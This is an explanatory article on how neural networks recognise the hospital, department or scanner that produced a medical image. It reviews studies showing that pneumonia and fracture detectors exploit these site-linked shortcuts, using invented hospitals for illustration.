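# Neural networks that identify the scanner, hospital and acquisition settings of a medical image

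## How hospitals and scanners leave traces in medical images

Neural networks, the programs behind most current software for analysing medical images, can often identify the hospital, department, scanner or laboratory that produced an image from its pixels alone. Researchers have shown this with chest, hip and knee X-rays, mammograms, brain MRI scans and microscope slides of tissue. Many of their networks are right almost every time, sometimes on images in which a doctor would see no sign of the source.

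The kind of network that identifies a hospital from an image is also used to diagnose disease. Hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, so a network that can recognise the hospital can guess at the diagnosis without using any medical evidence.

An acquisition signature is any regularity in an image that comes from how, where or with what device it was made, rather than from the patient's condition. Pathologists often call this a batch effect. The site is the hospital, clinic or laboratory the image came from. It is a loose label because it combines the equipment, settings, staff habits and local patients. The protocol is narrower and covers the settings and procedure for making an image, such as the X-ray exposure or the recipe for staining a slide. A source classifier is a model trained to predict any of these origins from the image.

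Eastgate and Westbrook are two invented hospitals that bought their machines from different manufacturers. Eastgate is a large city hospital with a busy intensive care unit, while Westbrook is a small suburban one that mostly sees patients who walk in and go home the same day.

### Name That Dataset

Researchers first tested whether a program can tell where a picture came from on everyday photographs. At the time, computer vision researchers measured their progress on public photo collections, most of which were meant to be as varied as possible. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 photographs from each of twelve collections and trained simple classifiers to name the collection, a game they called Name That Dataset. The best classifier scored 39%, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

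Part of that result reflects subject matter, since some collections held more city streets and others more countryside. So Torralba and Efros repeated the experiment on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views and another had many racing cars. When they trained a program to recognise cars on one collection and tested it on the others, its average precision (100% is perfect) fell from 53.4% to 27.5% on average.

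*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) ties capture bias, one cause of dataset bias, to the device and to the collector's preferences in viewpoint and lighting. Capture bias is the closest earlier concept to the acquisition signature.

Modern networks are much better at identifying which collection an image came from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on three very large collections of internet images and reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who had unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three fake ones. A network could memorise the training images, but it did no better than chance on new images. A source classifier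 that succeeds on unseen images has therefore found some real difference between the collections.

The difference in these photographs lay mostly in what they showed. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and the network still scored 68.4% on the smallest version. That finding does not carry over easily to medicine, where every frontal chest radiograph shows the same ribs, heart and lungs in roughly the same places, yet source classifiers still do very well there. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identified the source of chest radiographs from four public collections almost perfectly, against 25% for guessing. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack (2025) tested several networks on the same task and collections to find out whether diagnostic models might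 be exploiting such differences.

### Radiographs

To make a radiograph, a technologist sends X-rays through the body onto a flat detector, which measures how many arrive at each point. Doctors rarely see these raw measurements, because the manufacturer's software first adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and smooths out grain in its own way. If Eastgate and Westbrook X-rayed the same person on the same morning, the two pictures would differ slightly in texture all over. These differences are large enough to affect diagnostic software. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* found that models trained on one manufacturer's mammograms did significantly better on that manufacturer's images than on others.

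File handling adds further traces. The standard medical image format lets a hospital store a radiograph with low numbers meaning either black or white, and a note in the file header records which. If a researcher ignores the note when converting the files to ordinary pictures, one hospital's images can come out as negatives. JPEG compression can leave a subtler trace, a faint grid, because it divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each block. If a hospital always exports its images at the same quality setting, they can all carry a similar grid.

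Other marks are visible. Technologists place a small metal L or R at the edge of the image to mark the side of the body, and hospitals use different letters and put them in different corners. Some machines print text into the image, including the word PORTABLE. The field of view, or how tightly the technologist frames the chest, also varies between hospitals.

*What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post that accompanied a study of pneumonia detection, showed how such marks can affect a diagnosis. Its heatmaps divide a radiograph into 49 regions and compare the disease probability from each region with the average for the dataset. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart raised the network's score, but so did the word PORTABLE and the metal side marker. In another image, which the network ranked among the top 2.5% for pneumonia risk, the largest contributions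 came from the lower edges of the frame, while parts of the suspicious lung area counted against pneumonia. The author suspected that the framing identified the scanner or the protocol. This is plausible, but the heatmap can't confirm it because it shows only which regions influenced the score.

The word PORTABLE on a radiograph usually means that the patient was too ill to travel to the fixed machine in the radiology department, so a technologist took the picture at the bedside with a mobile machine. In bedside pictures, the X-rays usually pass through the patient from front to back, with the detector behind them, whereas patients who can stand are normally X-rayed from back to front.

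Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared front-to-back and back-to-front views in 112,104 chest radiographs from a public American collection. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high for front-to-back images, and the odds of a label for an enlarged heart were 1.19 times as high. These figures reflect differences in both the patients and the view. Patients who need the front-to-back view tend to be sicker, and the view itself enlarges the heart's shadow because the heart lies farther from the detector. Yayan had no images of the same patients in both views and so could not separate the two effects. The collection also records only the view, not the type of machine, for which the view is an imperfect stand-in.

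The link between portable machines and illness also depends on hospital practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British hospitals had another reason to use these machines, because staff could clean them quickly and move them to quarantine wards. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* estimates that 14.3% of radiographs from infected patients and 16.7% from uninfected patients in its UK collection came from portable machines, so the type of machine would have been very little help in identifying infection there. The estimate is rough because the file headers named a portable device in only about 1% of cases, and the team inferred the rest from the scanner model.

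### MRI scans and tissue slides

An MRI scanner uses a strong magnet and radio pulses to make hydrogen nuclei in the body give off a weak radio signal. A stronger magnet yields more signal, so images from a 3-tesla scanner, which Eastgate might own, have less grain than those from Westbrook's 1.5-tesla scanner. The contrast between types of brain tissue also differs. Tissue near the coil that receives the signal looks brighter, which creates smooth shading across the image. The pulse sequence, the timing of the radio pulses, determines which tissues appear light and which dark. The scanner records how strongly patterns of different fineness are present, and reconstruction software calculates the image from those measurements. Manufacturers filter the data differently, so their images differ in smoothness and in the faint ripples beside sharp edges. Ordinary MRI brightness also has no fixed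 unit, so a value of 400 may not mean the same thing at Eastgate as at Westbrook.

CT scanners, which build cross-sections from many X-ray measurements, vary in a similar way. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* attributes part of the difference between manufacturers to their detectors and reconstruction methods.

Images of tissue slides can pick up traces at several stages. Laboratory staff first fix the sample by soaking it in a chemical, usually formalin, to stop it from decaying. The length of the soak affects how cells shrink and how well they take up dye. Staff then set the tissue in wax, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stain it, most often with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Dye batches and staining times differ, so Eastgate's slides might look more purple and Westbrook's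 more pink. A slide scanner then photographs the glass at high magnification, and its lamp, lens and colour settings alter the colours further. Pathologists are used to slides of many shades, so these differences need not trouble them.

### Identifying a device from its noise

Forensic investigators made deliberate use of device traces before doctors worried about them. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, explains how to match a photograph to the individual camera that took it. The pixels of a sensor vary slightly in size and in the purity of their silicon, so some always respond a little more strongly to light than their neighbours. Fridrich writes the output of a sensor as

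Y = I + IK + τD + c + Θ

where I is the true light, K is the fixed pattern of over- and under-sensitive pixels, τD is the charge that builds up from heat even in darkness, c is a constant offset at each pixel, and Θ is everything random. The important term is IK. In a uniform mid-grey picture it shifts a typical pixel by less than one grey level out of 256.

To estimate a camera's fixed pattern K, an investigator takes several of its photographs, smooths each one and subtracts the smoothed version from the original. The residue W is mostly noise and contains little of the scene. The estimate of K at each pixel is ΣIW / ΣI², where I is the original pixel value and both sums are over the photographs. Using more photographs reduces the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern, and about twenty ordinary photographs can be enough. The pattern survives compression, and two cameras of the same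 model have unrelated patterns. Other traces, such as those left when the camera fills in missing colour values, are common to every camera of a model.

*CT-Scanner identification based on sensor noise analysis* built a reference noise pattern for each CT scanner and compared new images with it, though only in a small test. Ghareh Mohammadi and Sebro (2023), in *Radiograph Manufacturer and Model Identification Using Deep-RSI*, trained a network on knee, leg, ankle and foot radiographs from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to help detect forged images in patients' records. The network identified the manufacturer with 95% accuracy on legs and 99% on feet, with knees and ankles in between.

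One manufacturer supplied 62% of the knee images in the test, so a program that always named that manufacturer would be right 62% of the time. But the network also did well on most of the rarer manufacturers. Ghareh Mohammadi and Sebro had converted the radiographs to JPEG and shrunk them to 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking blends many original pixels into one, which should remove most of the noise of individual pixels. The network therefore probably relied on a coarser trace, perhaps the manufacturer's contrast processing.

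### From pixels to features

Deep-RSI is a convolutional neural network small enough to follow step by step. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers. The program lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the number above it and adds up the results. Then it slides the grid along and repeats the calculation. One filter might give large values at vertical edges and another at fine speckle.

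Deep-RSI starts with three filters of 5 by 5 pixels meant to suppress the anatomy and keep the residue, much as the camera investigator does. Another 96 filters process that residue, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Further layers of filters work on the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. These steps turn the image into a list of 6,272 numbers, called features, which a last set of layers combines into a probability for each manufacturer.

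The training program sets the filter values automatically. It compares the network's answer with the correct one, adjusts every value slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands of images.

A vision transformer produces the same kind of list in a different way. It cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a row of numbers. Each of its many layers then updates every row with information from all the others, giving more weight to the tiles that training has made relevant. Liu and He found that the type of network made little difference to the photograph game, with a vision transformer scoring 82.4% and a modern convolutional network 84.7%.

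Faint texture suits both kinds of network because it is everywhere in the image. Suppose Eastgate's processing raises the output of some filter by half a unit on average, while the anatomy makes that output vary by about 10 units from place to place. The difference is too small to detect at any single spot. But averaging over 10,000 independent spots reduces the variation to about 0.1 (10 divided by the square root of 10,000), so the half-unit difference becomes five times the noise. Radiologists look for shapes and learn to disregard grain, but training gives weight to any pattern that reduces the error. The processing also hardly varies from one patient to the next, whereas pneumonia varies in position and extent.

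### When the source predicts the diagnosis

Suppose two hospitals, Eastgate and Westbrook, each contribute 1,000 chest radiographs to train a pneumonia detector. Pneumonia appears in 300 of Eastgate's images and 30 of Westbrook's, so its prevalence (the share of images that show the disease) is 30% at Eastgate and 3% at Westbrook. Site is then a confounder, a variable that is associated with both the image and the diagnosis and distorts the apparent link between them.

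A model could learn nothing about lungs and still reach an AUC of 0.745 by giving every Eastgate image the same high score and every Westbrook image the same low one. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eastgate supplies 91% of the pneumonia cases and Westbrook supplies 58% of the healthy ones, so the pneumonia case outscores the healthy one in 53% of pairs and ties with it in another 43%. Within either hospital alone, every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5.

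The Eastgate texture has become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the medical evidence the model is meant to use. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, describe models for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, that learned to associate the condition with the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. The models then missed patients without a tube, who may still need treatment. People can see a chest tube in an image, but Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, point out that inspecting images one at a time works poorly when people cannot see the cue.

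An internal test uses unseen images from the training hospitals. The Eastgate model would score 0.745 again on such a test, because the two signatures and the two prevalences would be the same. An external test uses images from other sites, where Eastgate's texture may be absent or may be associated with healthy patients. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a paper on COVID-19 radiographs, notes that developers often run only internal tests.

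External tests can also miss shortcuts. According to the blog post on pneumonia models, doctors everywhere order portable radiographs for patients too ill to leave their beds, so a model that scores portable images higher may do well at a new hospital while still ignoring the lungs. A drop in performance does not prove that the model used a shortcut either, since the new hospital may have different patients or label its images differently.

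Researchers can also use a probe to find out what can be decoded from a trained network's features. They freeze the network's filters and train a very simple classifier on its features. Liu and He did this with a network that had learned from unlabelled photographs, none of them from the three collections in the game. The probe still named the right collection 76.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design that they had trained for the task from start to finish. A probe might also recover the hospital from the features of a pneumonia detector, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether the pneumonia score depends on the hospital.

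## Hospital and department recognised from chest radiographs

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector trained at one hospital works at another in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The blog post on pneumonia models accompanied this study. They then trained a second network to identify the hospital, to find out whether a detector could get that information from the image.

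The study used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. The Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government research hospital, supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care 3,807. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 at Indiana. Pneumonia was also far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Eastgate and Westbrook differ in the same way but by less, at 30% and 3%.

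The Mount Sinai and Indiana files mixed frontal and side views, so Zech and colleagues first trained a network to pick out the frontal ones. This is an easy task for a network, and one that Rajkomar, Lingam and colleagues (2016) built in *High-Throughput Classification of Radiographs Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* had already sorted all 1,377 of its test images correctly.

For the main experiments, Zech and colleagues used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with about seven million parameters, pretrained on everyday photographs. They shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels. They put all images of each NIH or Mount Sinai patient in either the training set or the test set, so the network could not succeed by recognising patients from training.

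The source classifier correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). Always predicting NIH would have been correct for 71% of the images. Accuracy may have been lower for Indiana because the network trained on fewer than 3,000 Indiana images, compared with more than 75,000 from NIH.

### Where in the image the hospital shows

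The last filters of DenseNet-121 produce a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each summarising one part of the radiograph. Zech and colleagues calculated from each cell alone the probability that the radiograph came from NIH. In 100 NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave a probability of at least 95%, with counts ranging from 21 to 49 per image. The corners contributed especially strongly, and in some images the heatmap highlighted the metal side marker there.

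The cells are less independent than this count suggests. By the last layer, each cell contains information from far more than its own forty-ninth of the image, so a marker in one corner can affect cells some distance away.

A cleaner test is to give the network only a small patch of the image. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which of four public collections a patch came from: the NIH images, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston or PadChest from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They took the patches from the centre of the image, where there are no side markers. With equal numbers from each collection, guessing would be right 25% of the time. The networks reached 99.4% on patches of 128 by 128 pixels, 90.4% on 32 by 32 and 73.0% on 8 by 8.

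Even the smallest patches were enough to separate CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from NIH and PadChest in 99.6% of cases. File format could explain some of this, because CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR store images as JPEGs, while NIH and PadChest use PNGs, which discard no detail.

Dack tried to remove the obvious clues from the same four collections by converting every image to JPEG with the same compression setting, cropping it to the lungs and blacking out the two top corners, where markers usually sit. The best network still scored 99.28 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false identifications. It scored 98.96 when the images showed only the heart, the lungs and the large structures between them.

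Dack next tested which kind of information was left by shuffling parts of the images. Shuffling tiles barely lowered the score, to 97.81. Shuffling every pixel, which left only the mix of brightness values, lowered it to 62.52. The score must therefore depend largely on fine texture, with overall brightness also contributing.

A network that received only thin outlines of the organs, with no texture, scored 88.62, which doesn't fit well with Dack's conclusion that anatomical structure is largely irrelevant. Lungs filled more of the frame in PadChest than in CheXpert, which might come from tighter framing or from different patients. The outlines also came from software that traces organs automatically and may trace differently on images from different machines.

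### What the hospital alone tells about pneumonia

The AUC of 0.745 that a model could reach from the hospital alone in the Eastgate and Westbrook example follows from a general formula. Let p be the share of pneumonia cases that come from the high-prevalence hospital, and q the share of healthy cases (here, images without the pneumonia label) that come from it. A random pneumonia case outscores a random healthy one with probability p(1 − q), and the two tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

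AUC = (1 + p − q) / 2

The combined test set of Zech and colleagues had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai, of which 34.2% were pneumonia cases, and 22,062 from NIH, of which 1.2% were. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about 2,869 of the 3,134 pneumonia cases (p = 0.916) and 5,519 of the 27,317 cases without pneumonia (q = 0.202). Ranking the images by hospital alone then gives an AUC of 0.857.

Zech and colleagues ran such a model, which ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's average prevalence, and it scored 0.861. The calculated value is slightly lower because it uses 34.2%, the figure for all of Mount Sinai's images. The study's accuracy figures imply that about 35.8% of the test images had the label, which raises the calculated value to 0.860.

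They then trained three pneumonia detectors, one on each large hospital and one on both. The table gives the AUC of each.

| Training images | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The detector trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, much higher than its 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. About 74% of the pairs in the combined set don't occur within either hospital alone. Most of these match a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH.

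Suppose a model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked the images within each hospital as well as this detector did. It would correctly order every pair made up of a positive Mount Sinai image and a negative NIH image, and misorder every pair of the reverse kind, which make up fewer than 2% of all pairs. Within a hospital, it would correctly order 80.5% or 73.3% of the pairs, depending on the hospital. Its AUC would be 0.931, the same as the detector's.

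The detector needn't have sorted the images that strictly, but by the same arithmetic it must have ranked the pneumonia image higher in about 98% or more of the pairs that matched a Mount Sinai pneumonia case with a healthy NIH case. The detector trained only on Mount Sinai images did so in roughly 90% of these pairs, and the one trained only on NIH images in roughly 80%. Neither could have learned that one hospital had more pneumonia than the other, so their success probably reflects real differences in how ill the patients looked. The share rose further only when Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals.

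Zech and colleagues report the statistically significant fall from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 at Indiana as a failure to perform as well at a new hospital. But Indiana is a single source with no easy pairs between hospitals, and 0.815 is slightly higher than the detector's score within Mount Sinai. The pooled detector also scored higher at Indiana than both single-hospital detectors. Pooling the hospitals greatly inflated the internal test score but did not visibly harm the detector in this comparison.

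Zech and colleagues set the cut-off so that each detector would catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in a given test set. The detector trained on both hospitals then correctly cleared 71% of healthy images in the combined set, but only 23% at Indiana. In a screening programme there, doctors would have to check more than three quarters of the healthy patients.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether the detector was using the hospital by changing how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Every cohort had an overall prevalence of 5%, the same in men and women, and only the division of cases between the hospitals differed. They tested each detector on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The third column below gives the result of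 the formula above for each cohort.

| Cohort | Prevalence at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Severe | 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH Mild | 1% and 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Balanced | 5% and 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai Mild | 9% and 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai Severe | 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

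The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the detector did on the internal test, whichever hospital had more of the cases. At Indiana, where the link between hospital and pneumonia could not help, every detector trained on an unbalanced cohort scored lower than the one trained on the balanced cohort. Internal scores were higher when Mount Sinai had more of the cases, perhaps because pneumonia was easier to detect in its patients to begin with.

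This experiment gives much stronger evidence than the source classifier does that the detector relied on the hospital. The classifier showed that the hospital could be identified from the radiograph, whereas in this experiment the detector's behaviour changed when only the link between hospital and diagnosis changed. Developers can build similar cohorts to test other detectors trained on data from several hospitals.

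The evidence for harm at new hospitals is weaker than the evidence for inflated internal scores. Indiana had only 39 images with the pneumonia label, and the 95% confidence intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced detector and 0.552 to 0.730 for Mount Sinai Severe. The significance tests compared each detector's internal score with its own score at Indiana, but did not compare the Indiana scores of different detectors. Still, the steady pattern across the cohorts suggests a real decline.

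The hospitals also labelled pneumonia differently. At Indiana, curators read the radiologists' written reports. NIH used software with handwritten language rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on 405 hand-labelled reports, counting an image as positive when the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. Mount Sinai's 34.2% prevalence therefore partly reflects its labelling convention, and a model that recognises the hospital also learns which convention applies. Equalising the prevalence doesn't remove this difference, because a positive label still means something slightly different at each hospital.

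The hospitals' patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images were taken with portable machines on the wards, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. Zech and colleagues lacked the detailed patient records needed to separate the effects of illness, labelling and equipment.

### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Compton and colleagues repeated the pooling experiment on a larger scale with their four public collections. They trained detectors for nine labels, which covered individual chest conditions, the presence of any of them, and the absence of findings. For each label, they compared a model trained on data from one hospital with a model trained on data from that hospital and a second one, testing both models on both hospitals.

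They measured accuracy separately for the diseased and healthy images from each hospital and recorded the lowest of the four results, rather than relying on the AUC of the combined test set, which a model can inflate by recognising the hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy, even though the models had then been trained on images from every hospital in the test.

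They then checked whether the hospital was responsible. Suppose Eastgate has more disease than Westbrook. A model that guesses disease from the hospital will be right about Eastgate's diseased patients and Westbrook's healthy ones, and wrong about the rest. In 37 of the 47 declines, accuracy rose in the groups where that guess is right and fell in the others. Better use of medical evidence would not be expected to lower accuracy in any group.

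The effect also depended on the condition. Adding a hospital's data almost always helped models that detect an enlarged heart but often hurt those that detect pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a model relies less on the hospital as a clue. They also caution that the collections may label some conditions differently.

A common remedy is to balance the prevalence by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. Balancing improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, but the balanced model beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing also hurt performance in 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, probably because it left fewer training images.

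Compton and colleagues also trained probes to predict the hospital from the features of each disease detector. The probes were nearly always right, even for hospitals absent from the detector's training data. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease the detector was trained to detect. A detector's features can therefore identify a hospital even when the detector cannot have learned any link between that hospital and the disease.

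### Two departments of one hospital

Training at a single hospital would not remove any differences between its departments. Zech and colleagues identified 31,076 Mount Sinai radiographs taken on portable machines with a recorded department: 28,841 from inpatient wards and 2,235 from the emergency department. They trained a network to tell the two apart, and it correctly classified all 5,805 inpatient and all 449 emergency images in the test set.

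Zech and colleagues found the explanation afterwards by looking through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so that air appeared white, and these images also had distinctive printed text giving the side of the body and noting the portable machine. The two groups of images looked obviously different side by side, but the researchers had not noticed this before the network's perfect score.

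Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The difference is statistically significant but of little use for prediction, because the wards supplied about 94% of the pneumonia cases and 92% of the healthy ones. The formula gives an AUC of only 0.51 from the department alone. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia detector used the department. Using it would have hardly improved the detector's predictions at this hospital, even though a network could identify the department perfectly.

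The gain would be larger if one machine mostly served intensive care and another mostly served outpatients. The PadChest collection, from one Spanish hospital, has a difference of this kind between its two makes of machine, Philips and Imaging Dynamics Company. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) divided the images by make. Their training set had almost equal numbers of images from each, but 219 of the images with a pneumothorax came from the Philips machines and only 29 from the others. In the test set the numbers were 78 and 4, so a program that knew only the make would reach an AUC of about 0.73.

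Pedersen and colleagues trained probes on MedCLIP, a network trained on radiographs and medical reports together. The final probe reached an AUC of 0.875 for pneumothorax over all test images, but only 0.801 on Philips images and 0.852 on the others. We would expect the overall AUC to be higher than both of these if the probe generally gave Philips images higher scores, as the detector of Zech and colleagues seems to have done with Mount Sinai's. But four positive cases are too few to confirm this, and the Philips machines may have been used for sicker patients.

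Pedersen and colleagues also attached probes at 17 depths in the network to find out where any shortcut entered. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread over the whole image affects the early layers, while a small object affects the later ones. The pneumothorax probes became more confident in the early layers, which would fit a difference in noise between machines. But images from the Imaging Dynamics machines also had a letter R in the corner, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell from the probes whether the noise or the letter was responsible.

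### Portable machines and the view

Zech and colleagues' department classifier used only images from portable machines, so it did not test whether a network can tell portable from fixed machines. They raise the use of portable machines as a possible shortcut for pneumonia detectors, but they did not train a network to recognise it or check whether their own detector relied on it. *Sensitivity and Specificity Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Detection of Pneumoperitoneum* (2020) compares portable with fixed radiographs, but only for how well networks detect free air in the abdomen, not for whether they recognise the machine.

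In *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CheXpert and PadChest to distinguish front-to-back, back-to-front and side views. The view is an imperfect stand-in for the type of machine. The researchers wanted a tool for finding mislabelled files, and about 3.3% of the view labels at their test hospital were wrong.

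The network identified the view correctly in 98.5% of 87,510 images from that hospital, which had supplied no training data, and its AUC was 1.00 for each view. It misclassified some back-to-front images of patients with large hearts and some front-to-back images of patients with small ones, apparently because it had learned to treat a large heart as a sign of the front-to-back view. The view is therefore a less purely technical property than a manufacturer's texture, because a patient's anatomy can make one view look like the other.

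Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, examined whether a pneumonia detector uses the view, working with 191,229 frontal radiographs from CheXpert. A DenseNet-121 trained to recognise the view reached an AUC of 1.0 on held-out images, and another trained to recognise the patient's sex reached 0.9997. Heatmaps for the view classifier highlighted side markers and printed text, but also pixels all over the image, including inside the lungs.

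They then trained a pneumonia detector and gave its output, a single number for each image, to a small second network. The small network could predict the view fairly well from that number alone, but could predict sex no better than chance.

The prevalence of the pneumonia label in CheXpert fits this result. The label applied to 2.39% of images of men and 2.42% of images of women, so knowing the sex would not have helped the detector. It was almost twice as common in back-to-front images (3.9%) as in front-to-back ones (2.1%). Disease is usually more common in front-to-back images, as Yayan found for most abnormalities in the NIH images, so the link between view and disease can differ between hospitals.

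Even a perfect detector would give high scores more often to back-to-front images, so some dependence on the view would be legitimate. But at these prevalences, a perfect detector's scores would separate the views with an AUC of only about 0.51, and the real detector's scores predicted the view much better than that. Other differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the excess, because predicting the view from the score does not show what in the image produced the score.

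Janizek and colleagues therefore changed the detector. They trained it together with an adversary, the small network that tries to guess the view from the pneumonia score, and alternated between improving one and the other. The detector's training minimised

−log p(y | x) + log p(v | s)

where x is the radiograph, y its pneumonia label, s the detector's score and v the view. The first term becomes smaller as the detector predicts pneumonia better. The second becomes smaller as the adversary gets worse at guessing the view, so training pushes the detector towards scores that do not depend on it.

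After this training the adversary did no better than chance. The detector's AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.747 on CheXpert but rose from 0.703 to 0.739 on MIMIC-CXR, which was not used in training. These figures are averages over three training runs, which varied by less than the differences between the methods. The standard detector had apparently relied on the view, which improved its performance on the Stanford images in CheXpert but reduced it on the Boston images in MIMIC-CXR.

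Janizek and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of equalising the prevalence across the two views. This meant deleting 77,117 front-to-back images, 35% of the training data, and the resulting detector did worse than the standard one at both hospitals, with AUCs of 0.684 and 0.689. Researchers can instead match the test images, as a study of hip fractures did, and keep all the training data.

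## Scanner model recognised from hip radiographs

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues reported the hip study in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). Badgeley and Zech had both worked on the pneumonia detector, where they lacked the records to separate the effects of equipment from those of illness. For the hip study, they had detailed information about each patient and how the hospital had handled each image.

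The dataset contained 23,602 hip radiographs of 9,024 patients, taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016 on 12 machines from four manufacturers. Software that classified the radiologists' written reports labelled 779 of the images (3%) as showing a fracture. The training set had 17,587 images, including 572 with fractures, and the test set had 5,970 images of other patients, including 207 with fractures.

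Besides the fracture label, the dataset included 19 facts about each image. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall. The other 14 described the hospital's process, such as the scanner model, the department, the technician, the radiation dose, whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority and how long the image waited for a radiologist to read it.

They ran every radiograph, at 299 by 299 pixels, through Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and kept its filters frozen. This gave 2,048 features per image, which they reduced to ten components with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted combination of features that varies most from image to image, and each later component is the combination that varies most in what remains. The ten components retained 68% of the variation, and they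 trained a probe on those ten numbers for each variable.

### Everything left some trace

The probes predicted all 20 variables better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture.

The perfect score for scanner model is for telling apart only the two most common machines. Badgeley and colleagues had reduced every variable to two options, and they did not test whether the probe could identify a scanner from among all twelve models.

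The features themselves provide stronger evidence of how much the scanner matters. Scanner model accounted for 59% of the variation in the first principal component (R² = 0.59) and was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. When the researchers plotted the images with similar features close together, the images grouped by scanner, and within each scanner by whether they showed the left hip, the right hip or both. Scanner model was the largest source of difference between the features, even though Inception-v3 had not been trained on scanners or hips.

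Some of the variables cannot have directly affected the image. The wait for a radiologist to read the film, for example, begins only after the film is taken. A probe can predict the wait only from related features of the image, such as signs of a machine that mostly serves the emergency department or bones that look old and frail. The year of the scan was also partly predictable (R² 0.39), perhaps because the hospital replaced machines over time.

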